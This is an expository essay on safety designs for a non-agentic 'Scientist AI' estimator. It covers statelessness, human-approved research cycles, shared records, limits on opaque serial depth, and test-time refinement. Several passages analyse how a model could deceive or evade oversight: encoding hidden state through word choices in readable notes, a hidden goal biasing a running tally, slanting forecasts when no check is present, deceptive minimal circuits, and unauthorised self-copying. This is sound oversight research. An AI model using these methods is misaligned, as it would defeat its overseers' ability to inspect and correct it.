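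Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Recent results are fairly encouraging. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated six language models with newer text and found that five of them also improved on questions about the period before their original cutoff. At Bosch, Feuerriegel studied 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. *TFGN* still describes forgetting as an open problem for large models that are updated without retraining on old data. Developers of a Scientist AI could keep the old data and mix it with the new, but training would take longer.

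They would also have to repeat their safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification, because every benchmark report, attack test and external approval applies to one set of weights. This objection is especially strong for an estimator whose neutrality matters so much. Ten rounds of retraining would require ten rounds of testing, and a developer under pressure might shorten the later ones.

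Retraining brings back some state, since the new data include the effects of the old network's answers. But this happens in large, infrequent steps, and people choose the data. No network carries anything from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues also want the Scientist AI to have access to all existing human theories, so that it can weigh each one as a hypothesis. Its training might otherwise never come across a good theory. But this access doesn't help it find anything new.

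### A research cycle that people run

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed dividing scientific work between the network and people. The network forms theories from the existing data and suggests experiments that would help tell them apart. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

The network would choose its suggestions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the theories. After one wet morning, with the sprinkler theories at 0.6875 and 0.3125, about 0.90 bits of uncertainty remain. Checking the grass again tomorrow would remove only 0.04 bits on average, because both theories allow for wet and dry mornings. Turning on the tap to test the sprinkler would remove all 0.90 bits, so the network would suggest that test, and a person who followed the suggestion would save weeks of observation.

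Real experiments are too numerous to compare one by one, so the 2025 plan trains a separate generator to propose informative ones. To create synthetic training data, the system picks a possible experiment, samples a theory, and then samples the result the experiment would have if that theory were true. A second network learns from many such cases to estimate an experiment's information gain, and the generator learns to propose experiments with high estimates. The Scientist AI also checks proposals for danger before anyone carries them out.

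Fornasiere and colleagues stated the limit more sharply in 2026. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both. It performs no experiments and has no drive to seek one that would distinguish between them. This is compatible with the 2025 plan as long as a person asks for a useful experiment and decides whether to do it. People have to supply the curiosity and the persistence to follow a question through many cycles.

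The cycle restores much of the network's usefulness in fields where experiments are slow, because a few hours of human thought add little time to an experiment that takes a month. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) recommends a similar division of labor for biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Scientists would choose the experiments, and the AI would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

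In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a candidate solution almost immediately, so requiring human approval would slow the work down. One TTT-Discover run makes 25,600 attempts. A person who spent a minute approving each would need about 427 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

Although the network has no memory, the research cycle retains state through the data and the people who remember what they were trying to find out. Bengio and colleagues said that their system would become an agent if its outputs and new observations went back into its next query. The research cycle does almost the same thing, except that a person decides what to do at each turn. If a laboratory approved every suggestion automatically, that difference would disappear without any change to the network. The cycle's safety therefore depends on how often people reject or alter suggestions.

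### A written record that people approve

The remaining substitute is an external record of theories and results that people can read and correct. *LabBook* gives some idea of how much this could restore. Access to the log alone, with the agent's own notes erased every round, closed about 85% of the gap between no memory and full memory. This should encourage cautious designers, because the agent's notes are the part most like the private memory that statelessness is meant to exclude. However, the log also contained programs the agent had written, so it wasn't only a record of outside facts.

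A large shared record can support a long investigation. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, the system assigns up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or search the literature, adds summaries of their work to a common record and uses it to plan the next cycle. An average run reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Seven groups of scientists who worked with the system estimated that a run of 20 cycles did about six months of their own work. They also reported that the number of valuable findings grew with the number of cycles. Mitchener and colleagues did not report how the system performs without the record, so it is unclear how much the record contributed to these results.

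Every statement in Kosmos's final reports cites a paper or code, so people can check it. When independent experts examined 102 statements from three reports, they judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis but only 57.9% for statements that combined or interpreted findings. A cumulative record would most need to carry forward statements of the second kind. If a later conclusion rested on two of them, and their errors were independent, both would be right only about a third of the time. People currently can't intervene between Kosmos's cycles, though pausing for approval after each one would mean only 20 interruptions.

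Records also fail for mundane reasons. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that compiled a digest from the first line of each report. Every report opened with the same standard text, so the digest contained nothing useful until the agent changed the rule.

Written memory is easier to correct than weights. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they learned. One had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from its files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals did not change. An overseer who found a dangerous technique in an agent's files could remove it the same way, though the network might discover it again.

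Readable text can still carry hidden state. After 50 rounds on a set of programming problems, *LabBook*'s notes averaged 4.9 kilobytes, or around 800 words. A person can read that in a few minutes, and the full log was 111 times longer. But 4.9 kilobytes is about 39,000 bits, and a code that used 1% of them through choices of wording could carry 390 bits, about six times as many as the twenty answers in the earlier example took. Designers could reduce the room for hidden state by letting people write the entries, or by restricting the network to a fixed form with a theory, a result and a number.

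A record of that kind could come close to carrying a posterior forward. *Belief Memory* (2026) tested an agent whose memory stores probabilities for competing conclusions. The agent completed about 60% of a set of simulated household tasks, but only 22.6% when the researchers stopped it from adding new conclusions. For the Scientist AI, the record could list each theory with a running total of how well it has predicted the results so far. The network would read each new result once, and would reread the old results once for each new theory. If researchers proposed 20 new theories during 1,000 experiments, the network would read at most about 42 million tokens in total. Each query could be short, which would also avoid the trouble with long inputs. This works best when the theories make precise predictions and the results are independent given a theory.

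The running total amplifies the kind of consistent bias that a hidden goal would produce, even when people have read and approved every entry. If the estimator favours one theory by 1% each time it scores a result, then after 1,000 results the odds in favour of that theory will be too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Statelessness partly remedies this, because an auditor can resubmit an old result with the theories' names swapped or their order reversed and check whether the preference remains.

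## A fixed limit on computation per answer

A stateless network has to finish its reasoning about a query before it answers, because it cannot save partial results for later. Limiting the computation per answer therefore limits how long any one piece of hidden reasoning can be. Designers hope to allow enough computation to estimate probabilities but too little to scheme.

### What one pass can compute

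Most large language models are transformers, networks that send text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on every token at once, using the results of the layer below. Making the network wider increases the work done in each layer but adds no sequential steps. A pass through 26 layers is 26 rounds of parallel work, whatever the query.

Some problems are poorly suited to a network with a fixed number of layers. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a query lists a series of shuffles. A person would follow the ball one shuffle at a time, but a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds this way, and a million take 20. The number of rounds therefore still grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers doesn't.

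Earlier proofs show that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve such problems at every length, assuming some standard conjectures in complexity theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what changes if the model can write intermediate steps first. Each token it writes becomes new input, so the model gets another full pass through its layers that builds on its earlier work. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

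| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that suits circuits of fixed depth |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

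The limits apply to standard transformers. The positive results assume a slightly modified design and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Later work is consistent with these findings. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that, in practice, written steps let a network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

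These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't settle what happens on a particular query. If each round of combining shuffles took two layers, a 60-layer network could follow about a billion (2³⁰) shuffles, far more than would fit in a query. A depth limit is most restrictive on problems such as working out what follows from a long list of if-then rules, where each conclusion may depend on an earlier one and nobody knows a general way to shorten the chain.

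### Moving the search into training

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that limited time makes a learned optimizer less likely to form. Either training can do the work of finding good behaviour in advance and store the results as rules, or the network can search for good behaviour each time it runs. Their toy model measures this work in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend across N kinds of task, each of which needs different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of the training budget. Each task then gets

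(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a search costs 500. With no search, each task gets 1,000/N bits from stored rules.

| Kinds of task | Stored rules only | With a 20-bit search | With a 2-bit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.5 | 2.5 |

With ten kinds of task, training does best by storing rules. With 100, it does best by building a search, unless a time limit cuts the search to 2 bits. With 1,000, it does best by building a search even under that limit. A weaker search would probably also be easier to build, which would favor search further. An inference network meant to answer any question belongs at the bottom of this table, where a time limit helps least. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest restricting the range of tasks, which would suit a Scientist AI built for one branch of chemistry better than a general one.

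They expected that rules alone would not be enough to play chess well, so a network that learned to do so without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. They also worried about networks that predict people's behaviour. Because people plan, such a network may need machinery for representing plans, and it could reuse it to make plans of its own.

A search procedure is compact. A general method of finding a path through a long maze, for example, takes less space to write down than a list of every turn. Limiting a network's storage therefore favours search, while limiting its running time discourages it. On this argument, a designer should reduce the number of layers but keep the number of parameters the same, so that the network has plenty of room to store rules and little time to search.

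### The smallest circuit

Hubinger and his co-authors took the time-penalty argument to its extreme and conjectured that neither the shallowest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest gates can be a learned optimizer. They called this conjecture speculative.

The idea came from *Open question* (Christiano, 2018), which considers a hidden agent that predicts well only because good predictions keep it in use. Before each prediction, the agent decides whether to predict well, and during training it always decides to. A circuit with fewer gates could leave out this decision and simply predict well. With no decision to make, it could never switch to predicting badly. Christiano had no proof and saw a serious obstacle to finding one. The agent's reasoning might be so scrambled into the useful calculation that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit.

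*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the conjecture fails when the task itself involves learning. Suppose each query contains a new set of labelled pictures and asks for the label of one more. The fastest solution may be to train a small model on the labelled pictures and then run it. The whole circuit is as small as possible, but the model it trains need not be, because the quickest training method may produce a slower model than a longer search would find. If that model is deceptive on some task, the minimal circuit gives deceptive answers.

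This depends on two assumptions, that learning is the fastest solution and that it sometimes produces a deceptive model. One commenter disputed the first, arguing that a circuit with the right behaviour built in would be faster than one that had to learn it. Hubinger replied that building in the behaviour takes more computation with every additional task, while a learning procedure takes about the same amount each time. Neither proved the point. Hubinger concluded that a preference for fast programs might still be part of a solution but could not be all of it.

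The counterexample closely resembles the Scientist AI. A stateless estimator that receives the results of 1,000 experiments in one query has to learn from them while it answers, so its designers can't assume that all the learning took place in training, where they could test the outcome.

Later proposals favour using less computation instead of setting a fixed limit. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) proposes changing training to favour programs that use less computation, since a deceptive program has to use some to plan its deception. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned preference for speed can largely prevent deceptive optimizers from being favoured for their simple goals. It sets aside the possibility that a network picks up a goal early and then protects it from further training.

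Ordinary training does not favor using less computation. Developers choose the number of layers before training, and a layer takes the same time to run whether or not it does anything useful. A fixed limit is therefore weaker than a penalty, because it rules out computation beyond the limit but does not discourage a network from using everything within it.

### When computation is scarce

Bengio and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that a fixed limit might discourage scheming. An inference network never has enough computation to calculate exact posteriors, whether the limit is its size, its training time or the time it has to answer. If it used some of that computation on a long-term plan for taking over, its predictions would be less accurate somewhere else, and training penalises inaccuracy. The paper combines this with an argument that theories containing hidden agendas take longer to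 describe.

The argument depends on computation being scarce where the scheming happens. A network large enough to handle molecular biology has layers to spare when someone asks about a wet lawn, and using them for something else would not reduce its accuracy on that query. Its parameters are harder to spare, because every query shares them. Even so, a scheme that occupied a million parameters in a network of 100 billion would take up only 0.001% of them, and the loss of accuracy might be too small for training to remove the scheme. Scarcity is a better argument against an elaborate plan that the network works out anew for each query than against a compact habit.

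A tighter limit on computation would strengthen the argument but make the network worse at science. Bengio and his co-authors describe how limited computation affects which theories a network can use. The equations of quantum physics govern large molecules, but calculating a molecule's properties from them takes too much computation, so the network would rely on approximate theories from chemistry, each of which works only within its own domain. Tightening the limit would push the network towards rougher approximations, though the network could recover some accuracy by reasoning for longer.

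### Measuring opaque serial depth

Layers are a poor unit for limiting depth, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers involve more steps than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth instead. This is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read.

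To calculate a model's depth, researchers treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or applying a function to one number. They mark the points that people can read, usually the input and output tokens, and find the longest path between two such points that does not pass through a third. The model's depth is the length of that path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any model look shallow.

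For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output takes nine steps. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, adds the results in pairs and applies a function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. Widening a layer adds few steps by this count, since adding a thousand numbers in pairs takes 10 steps and adding a million takes 20.

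Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable for a real model, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen et al. calculated such bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

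The largest Gemma model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the input adds just 20 steps to the largest model's total. The researchers released a program that takes seconds to estimate the depth from a model's code, without a trained model. Its figures for the Gemma models are about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand.

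They ran the program on a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. Such a model contains many alternative subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They used much shorter inputs for this model, but by their formula that accounts for only about 130 steps of the difference. This kind of design combines a lot of storage with few sequential steps, which is desirable according to the time-penalty argument.

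*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) refines the measure, mainly by adding a rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned the meaning of its tokens from material that people can understand, such as text or code. Developers must not then add tokens without such meanings or make existing tokens encode the network's internal states. This rule makes it possible to determine a model's depth before training begins. The drawback is that the model's written reasoning still counts as readable even if ordinary training gradually makes it unintelligible.

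They also allow each step to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers that look back over a short stretch of text, at 73 steps each, and four that look back over all of it, at 79 each. Producing the output takes 32 more:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half the 4,490 in the table for the same model, so anyone who sets a limit has to specify the counting method along with the number.

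Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in ordinary written steps had a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure was an artefact, because about 12,200 of its steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers. The procedure has no learned parameters, so it could hardly hold a plan.

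Other designs could increase depth much faster. A looped transformer sends its results through the same layers several times before producing a token, and looping the whole stack ten times multiplies its depth by ten. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's internal state back into the first layer in place of a written token, so a thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand. Brown-Cohen et al. point out that a memory storing unreadable internal states removes the bound, because each call can continue the work of the last. A depth limit therefore works only if the network is also stateless.

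An estimator that reads a query and returns a probability produces no intermediate text, so all its reasoning is opaque. A bound on opaque depth therefore applies to all the reasoning behind its answer.

### What models already do in one pass

Most of the several thousand steps in this bound are the additions inside matrix multiplications. Tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning give a better idea of how much reasoning fits into a pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that require several facts in sequence. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86.

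| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model did about as well as guessing on four facts. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he marked as wrong any answer that included it. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden and inflated Gemini's scores.

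The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer, yet it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two facts and from 18% to 34% on three. The extra tokens add almost nothing to the depth, but they let each layer do more work in parallel. Limiting only the number of layers therefore leaves this source of computing power unrestricted. Limiting the length of the query as well would help, but a stateless network needs long queries to take account of past experiments.

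Recalling facts seems to be part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step problems correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. An earlier paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), trained models on invented facts so that they couldn't rely on memorised combinations. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out intermediate steps, though they could succeed when one of the facts was real. If one document described how auditors work and another said who the auditors are, a network that had seen both only briefly in training might therefore struggle to combine them. This would be much easier if the query included the documents.

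In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt also estimated that Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fails half the time on mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes if it has to answer immediately. This time horizon had been doubling every nine months, although a model supplied the estimates of human time. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 1.22 for the depth of open models. The two trends come from different sets of models, and the depth of most leading models is secret. But Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models seem to be able to do more in each pass without getting much deeper, so a depth limit that looks safe for one generation may be too loose for the next.

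### Goals that need little search

The garden example from the discussion of memory shows what a depth limit can and can't prevent. The network gained from slanting its rain forecasts, but only after the homeowner got rid of the rain gauge. To find the best policy, it would have to compare the long-run value of honest and slanted forecasts in each situation. One standard method starts with a rough guess at these values and improves it in rounds. When each morning counts for 1% less than the one before, about 460 rounds bring the error below 1%. With two situations, a single equation gives the answer directly. With thousands of interacting situations, there may be no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors cite a 1987 result implying, under widely believed conjectures, that shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems like this in general.

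Sheffield and colleagues make a similar point about the behaviour that worries them most, such as starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. A network can consider many strategies in parallel, but it probably also has to develop one, find its flaws and revise it. A depth limit makes these steps hard to complete in a single pass. The limit protects most in unfamiliar situations, where the network has no ready-made plan.

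The finished policy in the garden is much simpler than the planning behind it. The network only has to check the query for a rain gauge, which a few layers could do. A depth limit could not exclude such a rule and still leave the network useful, because honest forecasting also requires finding a detail in the query and adjusting the answer.

If a depth limit leaves a network too little computation per answer to work out a rule for slanting its forecasts, that work has to happen during training, where the limit does not apply. Training, however, keeps what improves accuracy, and slanting forecasts does not improve it. Consequence invariance therefore complements a depth limit, because it applies to training. Even with both in place, the network could copy a rule from its training data, which include many descriptions of people deceiving each other, and adapting a known method of deception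 takes much less computation than inventing one.

Limiting time can also make a learned optimizer's objective worse. According to the 2019 paper on learned optimization, if an optimizer forms despite a time penalty, the penalty favours one that pursues an approximation of the intended objective that is easier to compute. For example, a network asked why a lawn is wet should search for the explanations that best fit the evidence, but with less time it might search for one that the person asking would readily accept. Both searches usually give the same answer, so they would be hard to distinguish during training.

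*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises a related problem with training a network to report what another model has worked out. The network can either translate the model's conclusions directly or imitate what a human would conclude. The computation needed for direct translation may grow without limit as the model gets more capable, so a penalty on depth could favour imitation. An estimator that imitated human conclusions would repeat common human mistakes, which its human supervisors would be the least likely to catch. Developers could test for this by training networks of several depths and asking them questions to which most people believe the wrong answer. If the shallower networks gave the popular answer more often than their general accuracy would predict, the limit would be pushing them towards the wrong objective.

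## Spending more computation to refine an answer

An amortized network is fast because it uses the same weights for every query, but this also makes it less accurate. Weights that do reasonably well across millions of queries rarely match a calculation made for one query alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortization gap. A system can recover much of the loss by computing for longer before it answers, but a strict limit on computation prevents this. Longer computation might also allow more hidden optimization, and how much more depends on whether the computation happens in program code, in written text or inside the network.

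### Where the accuracy goes

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated this loss from another one and measured both. Write x for what somebody observes, such as wet grass, and z for its hidden causes, here the rain and the sprinkler. The network proposes a distribution q over the causes, and the variational bound scores it:

L[q] = the average of log(p(x, z) / q(z)), with z drawn from q.

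The bound is at most log p(x), and it reaches that value only when q is the exact posterior. Calculating it requires the probabilities of single rows of the table but never their total, so it stays usable when the table is astronomically large. If q* is the best distribution of the kind the network can express, the shortfall splits into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

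The first bracketed term is the approximation gap, which comes from limiting the kind of distribution used. The second is the amortization gap, which comes from the network missing the best distribution of that kind for this query.

Many networks treat hidden causes as independent to keep the calculation simple. When the grass is wet, however, rain and the sprinkler are linked, because if one did not happen, the other must have. A network that treats them as independent can satisfy this constraint only by assigning one of them a probability of 1. Its best option is to assign 1 to the sprinkler and 0.2 to rain. Suppose the actual network, which must also handle every other query, gives 0.3 for rain.

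| Distribution | Rain | Sprinkler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.4545 | 0.68 | −0.821 |
| Best with independent causes | 0.2 | 1 | −1.204 |
| The network's answer | 0.3 | 1 | −1.232 |

The scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The approximation gap is 0.383 nats and the amortization gap is only 0.028. Extra computation helps only if the method can reach the right answer. Here, closing the amortization gap would move the answer for rain from 0.3 to 0.2, further from the true value of 0.4545.

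### Refining the network's guess

The simplest refinement starts from the network's answer and improves the bound for this one query by gradient ascent, without changing the weights. With a step size of 4 on the log-odds of rain, the estimated probability of rain in the lawn example goes from 0.3 to 0.214, then 0.205, then 0.202. Researchers optimized each case separately before they adopted amortization, which they turned to because, as *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) explains, the separate calculations require so much computation. Starting from a trained network's guess combines the two approaches, and *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives this as one way to reduce the amortization gap.

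Learned iterative refinement replaces the fixed step rule with a second network, which takes the current guess and the slope of the bound and outputs the next guess. This network is trained to reach a high score in a few rounds, so it can learn to take larger or better-aimed steps than plain gradient ascent. The drawback is that the rule it follows comes from training and was not written by a person.

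Both methods stay within the kind of distribution the network can express. Importance sampling can go beyond it. The network proposes many explanations, and the scaffold gives each one a weight of p(x, z) / q(z), which is large for explanations that the network proposes too rarely. Suppose another network proposes rain with probability 0.5 and, independently, the sprinkler with probability 0.8. A typical batch of 1,000 proposals looks like this:

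| Proposed cause | Proposals | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 400 | 0.15 | 60 |
| Rain only | 100 | 1.4 | 140 |
| Sprinkler only | 400 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the proposals included rain, but those explanations have 200 of the 440 units of weight, so the exact answer is 0.4545. Real batches vary, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.07 with 100 proposals and 0.007 with 10,000. Each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as much computation.

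This second network scores minus infinity on the variational bound because it proposes the impossible case of neither cause one time in ten. It is still a far better starting point than the distribution that scored −1.204. That distribution gives the sprinkler a probability of 1, so it never proposes rain alone, and the estimate stays at 0.2 however many samples are drawn. Its weights are all exactly 0.3, so a common check on importance sampling, looking for widely varying weights, does not detect the problem. Cremer and colleagues warn that this check can fail when the proposals miss an important part of the posterior.

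Long explanations are also difficult because small errors in each part multiply. If each of 300 independent causes made proposals 10% less efficient, it would take 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 2.6 trillion, weighted proposals to be as useful as one sample from the exact posterior. Sequential Monte Carlo makes long explanations practical by building them a few causes at a time. After each stage, the program drops partial explanations with low weights and copies those with high weights, though it may drop one early that later evidence would have favoured.

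### Explanations as hidden variables

For a network that works with language, z can be a piece of written reasoning. The probability of an answer is then

p(answer | question) = the sum over all explanations of p(explanation | question) × p(answer | question, explanation).

A system can't add up every possible explanation, but it can sample some and average their answers. The two theories about the sprinkler show why one sample is not enough. After one wet morning, the sprinkler would work in around 11 of 16 sampled explanations and be broken in the other 5, and their answers would average to the correct 0.625. A single line of reasoning would give either 0.4545 or 1, and the argument for either might be persuasive.

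Averaging works only if the system samples explanations in the right proportions. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to do this, using the training objective of a generative flow network. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximizes the score, so the model may settle on one high-scoring explanation and stop sampling the rest. In the lawn example, it could learn to sample only explanations in which the sprinkler works.

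Bengio and colleagues cited this work in 2025 when they proposed giving the Scientist AI a variable amount of time to deliberate. They compared a network's immediate answer to the fast, intuitive thinking known as System 1, which is prone to bias and manipulation. A slower stage would generate explanations, arguments and proofs before the estimator gave a probability, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches possible moves before it plays. Training would favour short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the estimate. The explanations would also have to be coherent, which the system would measure by the joint probability of their statements.

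Bengio and his co-authors call this computational uncertainty because it comes from too little computation rather than too little data. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and a quick estimate puts the chance at 0.6%, give or take 0.5 percentage points. A cautious guardrail has to block the action, since the risk could be as high as 1.1%. If further reasoning narrows the margin to 0.1 points, the guardrail can allow the action. A system that could not deliberate would be equally safe in this case but would refuse many harmless requests, which would give its users a reason to switch it off.

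The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in a training objective. Only new evidence, such as somebody trying the tap, can settle whether the sprinkler is broken. Yet the very short explanation "The sprinkler is broken" raises the probability of rain from 0.625 to 1, which appears to remove all uncertainty. An objective that rewarded confident answers would therefore train the generator to produce one-sided explanations. The reward should instead depend on how much an explanation narrows the error around 0.625. The scaffold should determine when that error is small enough to stop, because leaving this to the network would add another decision that nobody can inspect.

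The same deliberation could help defend against queries that an attacker has designed to produce a harmful answer. These queries exploit situations where the network's quick answers are poor. In the 2025 proposal, the system could detect the unusually high uncertainty and refuse to answer, or generate explanations and made-up cases to revise its estimate while handling the query. A fixed limit on computation would remove this defence as well as the accuracy gained from deliberation.

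### What extra computation buys

Cremer and his co-authors measured the gaps in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to describe each image with a short list of hidden numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. An inference network guesses the hidden numbers in one pass. To find the best possible guess, the researchers optimized it separately for each image. These are the results for the simplest kind of distribution, in nats:

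| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger inference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |

The amortization gap, the part of the loss that refinement could recover, was about half of the total loss for digits and 72% for photographs, so it mattered more for images that were harder to model. A somewhat larger inference network that still answered in one pass closed only 17% of the gap for digits and 27% for clothing.

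Refinement took a lot of computation, though. The optimization stopped only after about 1,000 steps without improvement, and each step averaged over 100 samples, so the researchers tested just 100 photographs. They started from a standard guess that ignored the image. Starting from the network's own answer should take fewer steps.

The simple approximation also affected what the model itself learned. When Cremer and colleagues trained a model of digits together with a simple inference network, the model learned hidden causes that a simple distribution could describe, with a gap of 1.43 nats. When they trained one with a more flexible inference network and then fitted the simple kind of distribution to it, the gap was 24.6 nats. The generator had adapted to the limits of the inference network it was trained with. The same could happen in the Scientist AI, where a tight limit on computation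 favours theories that are easy to apply. Refining only the final answers would come too late to correct this, so the extra computation would have to be available during training as well.

More fitting does not always help. The measurements above come from training images, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an inference network with too much capacity can overfit them and perform worse on new ones. The Scientist AI has some protection against this, because its world model can generate as much synthetic training data as its developers' budget allows, but its inference network could still overfit to a flawed world model.

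Language models perform much better when they work longer. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, solved 12%. Limiting o1 to one attempt would thus have left almost four times as many errors as allowing a thousand. Two results from 2026 also fit the pattern of improvement with more computation. Gemini 3 Pro gained 14 points from filler numbers, and TTT-Discover beat the best human-written graphics program.

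Results in mathematics and programming make this approach look better than it would elsewhere, because a computer can often check the answer. Nobody can check a probability forecast of 0.4545 against the outcome of a single morning, and taking the most common of 64 biased forecasts does not remove the bias. There seems to be no published measurement of how accuracy changes with computation for an estimator like the Scientist AI's. A strict limit would clearly reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss is uncertain. It is probably largest on the hard scientific questions that people would most want the system to answer.

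### Search written in code

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that programmers could write the search themselves. The network would provide only the objective, as a game-playing network rates positions, and ordinary code would search through the options. The more search the code does, the less useful it is for the network to learn its own. Gradient steps, importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo are all procedures of this kind. Their rules are written in the code around the network, where anyone can read them, and they stop when the query ends.

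Their own toy model shows that hard-coded search is a good substitute for learned search only where accuracy levels off as optimization increases, a condition they left implicit. In the case with 1,000 kinds of task, stored rules supplied 1 bit of optimization per task and a learned search supplied 20.5. Adding 20 bits of hard-coded search raises the totals to 21 and 40.5. The learned search is still 19.5 bits better, so on questions hard enough that more optimization always improves accuracy, training favors it as strongly as before. If 20 bits are enough for a nearly perfect answer, however, stored rules plus hard-coded search suffice, and a learned search gains almost nothing.

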